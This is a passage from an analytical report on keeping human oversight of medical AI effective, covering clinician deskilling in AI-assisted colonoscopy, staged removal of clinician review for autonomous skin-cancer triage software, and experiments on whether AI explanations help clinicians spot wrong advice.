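Hospitals could investigate this by recording, for each adenoma removed, whether the software had marked it before the endoscopist reacted. If endoscopists began finding fewer unmarked adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, either the software would be missing fewer or endoscopists would be searching less. Running the old and new software versions on the same stored videos would help show which. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* recommends reporting polyps that the software misses,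 but warns against adding much to endoscopists' work. Automatic logging would avoid most of the extra work, though it would not reveal polyps that nobody found.

### How to monitor unaided skill

*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, recommends monitoring the adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators before, during and after AI is introduced. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular periods with the software off.

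A hospital has to measure its endoscopists' baseline performance before installing AI, because it can't measure their unexposed performance once they have started using it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before installation and 820 after. A manufacturer installing the software at many hospitals could also stagger the dates and use the hospitals still waiting to check whether detection was changing for other reasons, such as a suspended screening programme.

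After installation, a fixed calendar should determine which days are AI-free, as in Poland. If endoscopists could choose, they might switch the software off for patients they expected to be straightforward, and the unaided rate would reflect their choices as well as their skill. With AI off on one day in ten, a hospital would need to do 8,200 colonoscopies to get 820 unaided ones. That could take one hospital years, but ten hospitals doing 3,000 a year each could reach the total in under four months.

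Results for individual operators are much less certain. An endoscopist who does 300 colonoscopies a year would do only 30 without AI, and a detection rate of 28% in those 30 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. One experienced endoscopist's detection rate in the Norwegian trial rose from 14.3% in the first phase to 27.7% in the last, but the later figure came from only 47 colonoscopies.

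The Japanese team used a running total (CUSUM), which makes better use of sparse data. In a simple version, if an endoscopist's expected rate is 28%, the hospital adds 0.72 after each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma and subtracts 0.28 after each one that doesn't. The total stays near zero on average if the rate holds, and falls by about 6 per 100 colonoscopies if the rate drops to 22%. That fall is hard to distinguish from chance after 100 colonoscopies but fairly clear after 400. A hospital could use the total to decide whose technique to review, but not to prove that someone has lost skill.

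Analyzing video may eventually give faster results. *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, 2026) describes software that assesses colonoscopy quality from footage. If such a tool proved accurate both with and without detection software in use, hospitals could use it to compare the same operator's inspections under the two conditions.

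Planned AI-free days give better evidence than outages of how staff would cope without the software. Few hospitals will have enough colonoscopies during outages to calculate a useful detection rate, and a cyber-attack that disables the software may also delay routine appointments, which changes the mix of patients. Outages still test unaided performance, so hospitals should record when each one starts and ends to identify the affected colonoscopies.

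It is unclear whether those days would also preserve skill. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori says there is no established solution to deskilling. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on many days, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

### The cost of switching the software off

Some patients examined on AI-free days will have adenomas that the software would have helped to find. How many depends heavily on which estimate of the benefit is right. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, adenomas would be found in about 66 fewer patients over 820 colonoscopies without AI. The difference between AI and non-AI days in Poland after installation implies about 24. A more recent randomised trial reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* found rates of 54.7%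 with AI and 53.9% without it, which implies about 7. But in that trial AI also raised the detection of sessile serrated lesions, precancerous polyps that are harder to spot, from 6.0% to 9.0% of patients.

Most of the adenomas in question are small. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, concludes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) that it is uncertain whether the software increases detection of large adenomas. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps when the software is used, which may expose patients to unnecessary procedures without preventing cancer.

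While the benefit remains this uncertain, a limited number of days without AI seems justifiable, provided that patients know about them and the hospital uses the results. In ACCEPT, Polish patients did not have to give individual consent, partly because colonoscopy with and without AI were both routine care. That argument will weaken if AI becomes the standard of care or if trials show that it prevents cancer. NICE has allowed six products into NHS use for four years while their manufacturers gather evidence, including detection rates by polyp type and size. Its list of required evidence does not mention how endoscopists perform without AI, although this four-year period would be a good time to measure it.

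A hospital could also measure skill without withholding the software's help. The endoscopist would work from a screen without the AI's marks while a colleague watched a screen with them and pointed out anything the endoscopist missed before the camera moved on. Adenomas the endoscopist found before the colleague spoke would count as unaided detections. This would be safer for patients than a day without AI, but it would need an extra member of staff. It would also be a less realistic test of an outage, because the endoscopist might search less carefully knowing that someone was watching the AI.

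## Skin-lesion triage: when the clinician's confirmation could be reduced or removed

Some makers of skin-lesion software want to reduce the human check on purpose, whereas in colonoscopy it may weaken without anyone intending it. Their products analyse a close-up image of a mole or other lesion, usually from a dermoscope (a magnifying lens for skin), and estimate whether the lesion could be cancer. According to NICE's *Committee discussion* of one such product, British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year from primary care. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, but only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Software that could safely send home many of the patients without cancer would save scarce dermatologists a lot of time, but much less if they still had to confirm every decision.

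### Evidence that a human check can make results worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor in which AI agents find and analyse new studies as they appear, puts the average shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

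Neither average is specific to medicine, where later results are mixed. Physicians' edits tended to worsen g-AMIE's diagnoses. Radiologists did well with AI in the MASAI trial, but the trial had no AI-only group for comparison.

A regulator should expect that letting reviewers freely overrule a product more accurate than they are may do harm. The risk depends on which decisions they can overrule. A reviewer who can only turn a discharge into a referral can't dismiss a correct cancer warning, but needless referrals use up appointments and specialists' time, which can delay other people's diagnoses. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on the urgent skin cancer pathway waited longer than the 28-day standard to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out.

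### DeepX: planning to remove the check in stages

DeepX's software is meant for pharmacies as well as clinics. It gives specialists probabilities for different types of lesion, and other staff a recommendation on whether to refer the patient. A clinician may confirm the output before the patient hears it. In the AI Airlock, DeepX asked whether a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could let it reduce that confirmation in stages. A PCCP lists changes that a manufacturer may make without a new full assessment, because the regulator or certifying body has agreed to them in advance. The clinician might first move from making the decision to quality control, and later have no role.

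DeepX explored the idea only in a workshop, using slides and example data. Its case study, which the MHRA published, concludes that it is unclear whether a PCCP can cover greater autonomy. According to the MHRA's account of the workshop, participants thought that reducing oversight was likely to count as a significant change, and agreed that any change that raises a device's risk class should fall outside a PCCP.

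Removing the clinician's confirmation can increase the risk even if the model stays the same. If a model misses 50 of every 1,000 cancers and clinicians catch 60% of those misses, 20 cancers go undetected, and the manufacturer bases its risk assessment on that number. Without the clinicians, all 50 go undetected. The device may also move to a higher risk class, because software that replaces a clinician's decision can be classified higher than software that informs one.

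Small changes can also add up to a large one. A manufacturer might cut the share of cases that clinicians confirm from 100% to 90%, then to 80%, and so on. Each step could look minor, but ten of them would eliminate clinician confirmation. Workshop participants wanted PCCPs to state how much cumulative change should trigger a reassessment.

The MHRA notes that draft UK regulations from 2026 include PCCPs for devices that an outside approved body oversees, but not for Class I devices. Given the participants' objections, a PCCP seems better suited to setting the evidence and monitoring rules in advance than to authorising the final removal of the clinician.

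### DERM: discharge without a dermatologist

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), software from the London company Skin Analytics, can already discharge patients without a clinician's review. Its Class III CE mark, the highest class for a medical device, covers autonomous use. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts in England use DERM and that all 18 trusts in the South East region are introducing it from autumn 2026.

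Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM labels it benign, the service can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway and advise them to keep watching the lesion. If DERM labels it cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. Only the discharge is autonomous, and services can add a "second read", in which a clinician checks the lesions that DERM labels benign.

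NICE's *Recommendations* conditionally allow NHS use for three years while Skin Analytics gathers evidence. They call for regular monitoring of accuracy and for professional review of lesions in people with black or brown skin. NICE left the recommendations unchanged in March 2026. Its committee originally wanted more research first, but a panel found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions.

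NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises sites to consider starting with a second read for everyone. Sites can move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices", but NHS England does not specify how many cases that takes or what rate of missed cancers is acceptable.

### How many cancers DERM misses

The table shows the share of cancers that DERM detected without a second read. The last row is the company's own monitoring figure, as Stanciuc reports it, and the others come from NICE's committee.

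| Data | DERM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| NHS services, 2020–2023 (company data) | 97% (melanoma 95%) | none |
| Two NHS trusts, 2021–2022 | 96–100% | none |
| DERM-005 study | 94.0% (84.7–98.1) | images read by dermatologists: 97.0% (88.7–99.5) |
| DERM-003 study | 96.0% (92.6–98.0) | dermatologists seeing patients: 93.8% (90.0–96.3) |
| Company monitoring, 2026 | about 98% | none |

DERM alone probably misses between 2 and 6 of every 100 cancers. Neither comparative study established that it is as sensitive as dermatologists. DERM-005 included only 67 cancers, and the numbers detected by DERM and by dermatologists differed by about two.

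These rates also depend on knowing which discharged patients had cancer. The company data covered 85,955 lesions, but NICE's committee noted that only 27,747 came from hospital services with a recent version of DERM and had outcomes suitable for calculating sensitivity. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) had confirmed outcomes for 8,571 lesions from 14,500 cases at the two trusts. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary under the same title, note that the algorithm changed partway through. In their *Response*, Thomas and colleagues accept that criticism about missing outcomes was partly correct, but argue that it does not substantially undermine their results.

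Missing outcomes can make the software look better than it is. If DERM flags 950 of 1,000 cancers and only 20 of the other 50 are ever found, its measured sensitivity is 950/970, or 98%, although the true figure is 95%. A second read finds some of the cancers the software missed, so a service that stops it loses both a safeguard and a source of data about the software's errors.

The company also reports that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time, which presumably means that one in 200 of the lesions it clears is cancerous. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because if 6% of lesions were cancers, software that cleared every lesion would be right 94% of the time.

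### What the second read adds

NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Of every 1,000 cancers, DERM would miss 50, and reviewers would catch about 30 of those. At the two trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges, and nearly all of those patients would have been free of cancer. Unnecessary overrides would therefore far outnumber the cancers caught, but a needless appointment does much less harm than a missed melanoma.

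Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that, for a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals, dropping the second read would save about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000. If DERM can assess 75% of those referrals and 6% of them are cancers, the second read finds 13 or 14 cancers that DERM misses. That is about 67 appointments and £4,400 for each of these cancers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those cancers are and what the dermatologists would otherwise do with the time.

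### What replaces case-by-case review

Skin Analytics' quarterly reports compare DERM's sensitivity with preset targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. The body that certifies DERM reviews the company's safety reports. NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee the data, and NICE contacts the company every year to confirm that it is collecting the evidence.

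NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) calls for data on DERM with and without professional review. But in March 2026, NICE moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology (dermatologists assessing images remotely) from essential to supporting evidence. The analysis of accuracy with and without review is also supporting evidence, so the company could meet the essential requirements without showing how many cancers missed by DERM are caught by professional review.

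The plan also suggests that the company could track disagreement between DERM and clinicians to detect automation bias. Like the override rate, disagreement doesn't show who was right. It also can't be measured for discharges once the second read ends, because no clinician reviews them.

### What a regulator should ask for before each reduction

Before reducing or removing the clinician's second read, trusts should measure what share of DERM's missed cancers it catches. In a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals a year, DERM would miss only about 22 cancers annually, so the trust would need about four years to collect the 93 errors required for a reasonably precise estimate. Trusts should therefore pool their second-read results, and use cancer registries to find cases that both DERM and the clinician missed.

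A low catch rate isn't enough to justify removing the check. The rate may be low because nobody could see DERM's remaining errors in the image, or because the reviewers are rushing. A planted-error test using visible cancers would help show which. Without such a test, a manufacturer could get permission to drop a check because its customers had carried it out badly.

The regulator also needs to know how much harm the errors would have done if clinicians had not caught them. Ten missed melanomas are far more serious than ten missed basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. The manufacturer should therefore report the expected number of missed cancers per 10,000 patients by type and stage, with and without the clinician's review.

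Results by skin tone need their own threshold. Nobody in DERM-003 had black skin, and only 1% of people in DERM-005 did. More recent company data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE's committee considered the numbers small. If software misses none of n cancers, the upper 95% confidence limit for its miss rate is about 3/n, so showing that it misses fewer than 5% would take about 60 cancers with none missed. Black and Asian people account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in Britain. At that rate, they would account for fewer than 125 of the 25,000 cancers that Skin Analytics says it has found, probably with too few melanomas to judge separately. Keeping the second read for this group takes little work, because Skin Analytics says that it typically affects 2% to 4% of patients.

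After clinician confirmation is reduced, dermatologists should re-read a random sample of discharged lesions without knowing DERM's result. If 0.5% of discharged lesions are cancerous, detecting a rise to 1% would take about 4,700 lesions from before the rise and 4,700 from after it, even if the re-readers found every cancer. A trust that discharged 3,000 patients a year and sampled one in ten would need nearly 16 years to collect 4,700, but eighteen such trusts together would need less than a year.

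The manufacturer and regulator should also agree in advance what result would restore full review, such as a melanoma sensitivity below 95%. NICE can withdraw its guidance if data collection falls behind, but its plan does not set a rate of missed cancers that would lead to withdrawal. Review should also resume when the model version or type of camera changes, until new results are available. For example, Skin Analytics (2026) has announced DERM Zero, which works from a standard smartphone, and accuracy with a dermoscope may not carry over to it.

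A trust can restore review only if it has people to do it. Skin Analytics estimates that the South East rollout will free 13,500 consultant hours a year. If a trust fills its share of those hours with other clinics, it can't easily get them back, so it should arrange reserve readers before it stops the second read. Regulators could attach all these conditions to the staged authorisation that Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has proposed.

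### Accountability, rare errors and patients' wishes

If a clinician signs a discharge and the patient later turns out to have cancer, the patient knows whose judgement to question. Responsibility is harder to assign when the software discharges patients autonomously, but a signature offers little accountability if the clinician barely looked at the image. Instead of requiring a clinician to sign each discharge, the hospital could make a named clinician responsible for the whole service, with access to the monitoring results and the authority to suspend the software. That clinician could answer for a pattern of errors, but might not be able to explain why DERM cleared a particular lesion.

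Good average results can also hide rare but severe failures. A fault in one software version can recur at every trust that uses it, whereas dermatologists make different mistakes from one another. Random sampling would reveal a common fault but could easily miss one confined to an unusual form of melanoma. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, including those on the palms, soles and nails. Excluding them protects patients only if staff apply the exclusions correctly, so trusts should audit those decisions too.

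Many patients want a clinician involved. University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public chose between hypothetical tools. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, and people preferred tools that professionals use in GP surgeries to ones that patients use alone at home. The experiment did not cover a second read after referral to hospital. In an evaluation that NICE's committee considered, 21 people who had been offered DERM were highly satisfied, particularly with its speed, but some found the reassurance of a professional review important.

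NHS England recommends asking for informed consent before DERM analyses a patient's images. For that consent to be meaningful, patients need to know that a second read might find three more of every 100 cancers, and roughly how much longer they would wait for that read. Those who decline autonomous assessment also need a dermatologist to assess them.

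## Acute respiratory failure and chest X-rays: whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong advice

Software that leaves the final decision to a clinician often gives a reason for its output, such as a highlighted area on an X-ray or a written argument. This is supposed to improve safety because clinicians who can see the reasons will reject the output when the reasons are bad. Participants in a 2025 workshop held this view, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not a statement of policy. They thought explainability lets clinicians accept or override recommendations with confidence, but also wanted explanations tested carefully with the people who will use them.

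An explanation can help clinicians catch more wrong outputs only if it looks different when the output is wrong. The clinician then has to read it, recognise the difference and feel sure enough to override the software. If the explanation is equally convincing whether the output is right or wrong, it will make clinicians accept more outputs of both kinds.

### Biased models that revealed their reasons

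In JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong advice. They recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep blood oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The vignettes gave symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

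Two vignettes came without AI predictions, to establish a baseline. Three others came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, as Miliard describes in *JAMA research*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without, according to MDedge.

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model used to make its prediction. One biased model treated signs of old age as signs of pneumonia, and its explanations highlighted features such as low bone density in patients over 80. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia whom some clinicians diagnosed with it even though the highlighted areas were outside the lungs.

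The table combines the baseline accuracy in The Hospitalist with the changes reported by Healthcare Dive.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | not applicable |
| Standard model | 76% | 77% |
| Biased model | 62% | 64% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they used the biased model. With explanations, the drop was only 2.3 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Each group judged fewer than 700 vignettes with the biased model, which implies a margin of error of about five points. The explanations may therefore have prevented more than half of the drop, or none of it.

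The result counts against this kind of explanation in particular. The highlighting gave clinicians a usable clue, but it showed only which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. To reject the advice, they had to work out that the model was using bone density as a stand-in for age, and that this was a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. A sentence stating that the patient's age had raised the score would have spared them that inference, but the experiment didn't test one. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools that explain a model's reasons in terms clinicians can understand. In other products, the highlighting may also fail to reflect what influenced the model.

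*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations of medical images. Explanations that highlight the regions that influenced the software's output tended to improve clinicians' opinion of the software, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar examples or named clinical concepts did better in several studies, although the reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile.

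### Local and global explanations on chest X-rays

Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment published in Radiology in 2024. They recruited 220 American physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system, which was right in six cases and wrong in two.

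One group of physicians saw local explanations, which show why the software gave a particular result for a particular patient, in this case as boxes around the suspicious areas. The other group saw what the researchers called global explanations, which normally describe how the software behaves in general. These placed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis and stated that the software had found the two similar. That statement is also about one patient, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of boxes with examples than of local with global explanations.

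| | Local (boxes) | Global (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis after right advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Correct diagnosis after wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The false override rate was therefore 7.2% with boxes and 14.7% with examples. As in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the share of correct diagnoses after wrong advice is only a minimum for the catch rate. The 2.5-point difference in that share could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a ten-point loss with boxes.

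Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", meaning how quickly physicians accepted the advice. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the researchers warn that local explanations may worsen over-reliance on wrong advice.

However, if every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice counts as a miss, d′ (the measure of how well people tell wrong outputs from correct ones) is 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with examples, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The criterion is also higher with boxes, meaning physicians needed more evidence before overriding the advice. The boxes may have both made physicians less inclined to question the advice and made correct advice easier to check, since a box shows exactly where to look for a faint fracture. When the software correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians who saw a box got the diagnosis right,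 compared with 46% of those who saw an example.

The effect varied with expertise. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the software reported low confidence, while the other physicians did so only if it reported high confidence. Three-quarters of the participants were residents, who are still in training. Radiologists prepared the explanations by hand, so a real product's explanations might be less helpful. Because every physician saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

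### Written reasons from language models

Both experiments predate the common use of language models that can argue for a diagnosis in fluent prose. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most favourable recent result for such arguments in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, either unaided or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

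Accuracy was highest in the group given step-by-step reasoning, at 12.2 points above the unaided group, 9.7 above the group given the list, and 7.2 above the group given the plain diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The next table gives the share of cases in which radiologists followed the model's diagnosis, or the first diagnosis on its list. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

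| Output | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list fits this conclusion, but radiologists rejected wrong advice about as often with the plain diagnosis as with the reasoning, so better error detection probably doesn't explain the advantage over the plain diagnosis. Radiologists accepted more right answers when they saw the reasoning, and GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it did not. The advantage persisted after statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but there was no significant effect in the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally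 wrong.

Radiologists followed the AI's correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when its step-by-step reasoning was also correct and 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was faulty. These were different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that radiologists judged the output by its reasoning.

References to medical sources should be easier to check than an argument. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such references with 46 physicians working in dermatology. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

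When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if at least one citation seemed supportive, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if one did.

Citations that plainly failed to support the answer thus helped warn physicians, while a passage on the right disease could make a wrong answer look proven. But the second comparison rests on 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have judged the passages more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so we can't tell whether citations raised or lowered the catch rate overall.

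A smaller study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, had similar results. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from ChatGPT models. Better-written rationales made readers more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a chest wall mass as a synovial sarcoma. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

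Expertise offers some protection against wrong advice. More expert readers in that study accepted fewer wrong suggestions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, including ones written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people. Experienced physicians in those experiments were better at resisting wrong advice.

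In other studies, explanations improved clinicians' results, but it is unclear whether they helped clinicians catch errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with AI predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites an experiment in which explanations improved a combined score for accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Either gain could have come mainly from clinicians accepting more right advice.

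Where clinicians often ignore good advice, an explanation that persuades them to listen more could prevent many mistakes, even if it doesn't help them catch the software's errors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong when the AI was right followed its advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time.

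### Showing uncertainty or several options

There is little evidence from clinicians on whether displaying a model's uncertainty draws their attention to its errors. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model that displayed its uncertainty. They still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Adding an explanation of the uncertainty lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that the model had marked as uncertain, but had a mixed effect when the model was confidently wrong, which is when clinicians most need help.

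*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores influenced which advice general users accepted but did not improve their decisions, because the users struggled with the same cases as the AI. It also cites research in which hedged wording made general users accept less advice without making them more accurate.

An AI can also avoid overstating one answer by offering several options. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical care physicians, who chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI gave one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected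 the less directive formats to protect physicians from poor advice.

Physicians chose an optimal treatment most often when they saw a single recommendation (56.3% of decisions), compared with 47.9% when they saw options to consider and 42.9% when they saw options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, and no format was significantly better than the 47.1% that physicians achieved unaided. Following every recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different dose, and those choices were much more likely to be optimal than less similar ones.

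Evaluators of treatment software therefore need to score the final decision as well as whether the clinician accepted the advice, and they need to include difficult patients. On past records, the sepsis model's recommendations appeared better than clinicians' decisions overall, but not in several groups of complex cases.

### The test a regulator should ask for

A manufacturer that relies on explanations to make human review safe should compare clinicians' catch rate and false override rate with and without explanations. Assessors would randomly assign clinicians or cases to the two conditions and keep the software's outputs identical. Otherwise, the result would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of a better answer, as in the experiment with GPT-4.

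Testing whether clinicians spot wrong advice requires both right and wrong outputs. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* and *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* report experiments that used only right advice. Such experiments can show that explanations reduce false overrides, but they cannot measure the catch rate.

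The wrong outputs should be real errors the product has made, shown with the explanations it gave for them. An assessor who invents a wrong diagnosis also has to invent its explanation, and may make it more or less persuasive than the product's would be. Assessors can collect real errors from audits and shadow running.

Assessors should pair some wrong outputs with explanations that look good and others with explanations that look bad, because an average over both can hide a dangerous group, as it did with CORA. They can also replace the explanations with false ones while leaving the advice unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind, in which researchers shuffled the reasons given for insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If clinicians accept advice just as readily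 with shuffled reasons, they are probably responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Participants should match the product's users in specialty and experience, and have as little time as they would at work. The review of human-AI collaboration links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find very reassuring. For intensive care, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* offers a realistic study design. Doctors in a simulation suite examined a mannequin and patient data, then an experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them for a prescription. Some of the AI's recommendations were safe and others were unsafe.

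Let h₀ and f₀ be the catch rate and false override rate without explanations, and h₁ and f₁ the rates with them. With p and w again standing for the software's error rate and the relative harm of a missed error, the harm avoided per output is:

p·w·(h₁ − h₀) − (1 − p)·(f₁ − f₀)

Under the same simplifying assumptions as the invented example earlier, the results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrate the arithmetic, though not clinical practice. Explanations lowered the catch rate by 2.3 points, as mentioned earlier, but also lowered the false override rate from 30.1% to 25.4%. In 1,000 outputs of which 2% are wrong, that means about 46 fewer false overrides and about 0.5 more missed errors. The explanations would do more good than harm unless a missed error were about 100 times as serious as a false override.

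An explanation can be worth having even if it doesn't help clinicians catch the software's errors. But the manufacturer should then describe it as an aid to accepting correct advice, and shouldn't count it as a safeguard. If clinicians catch fewer errors with the explanation than without it, the explanation is itself a hazard that the manufacturer has to weigh against its benefits.

The test needs to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, assessors need about 356 responses to wrong outputs in each condition. For the same chance of detecting a rise in the false override rate from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300 responses to correct outputs in each condition. Fifty clinicians in each condition could provide these responses by reviewing about 53 outputs each, though these figures are again minimums.

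Once the software is in use, a hospital that already plants errors in simulated cases could hide the explanation in a random half of those cases. The explanation would stay available for every real patient. If clinicians have to click to see it, the log should also record whether they did, because even an explanation that works in a test can't help clinicians who never open it.

### Why surveys can't replace the test

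Asking clinicians whether they trust an explanation or find it useful costs much less than testing whether it helps them spot wrong advice. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* describes a survey in which 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. But clinicians who trust wrong outputs more will catch fewer of them, so this kind of answer doesn't show whether a product is safer or more dangerous.

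Clinicians may also not notice how an explanation affects them. In the chest X-ray experiment, the kind of explanation halved physicians' false override rate but did not significantly change how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment found the three formats similarly helpful, but those who saw the list followed wrong advice at least twice as often as the others. A regulator relying on a satisfaction survey would have had no reason to prefer one format.

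People can become more confident after seeing an AI's explanation without becoming more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which was not specific to clinicians, accuracy was 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

Clinicians' trust in the software may depend partly on whether its reasons match their own. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that clinicians who agreed with the AI's diagnosis trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with theirs. This overlap does not protect against mistakes that the clinician and the AI both make for the same reason.

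Surveys are more useful for finding out why an explanation failed. Divergent options confused several physicians in the sepsis experiment, and one complained of getting opposing recommendations with similar confidence. A manufacturer could use such comments to redesign the display and then repeat the test with right and wrong outputs.

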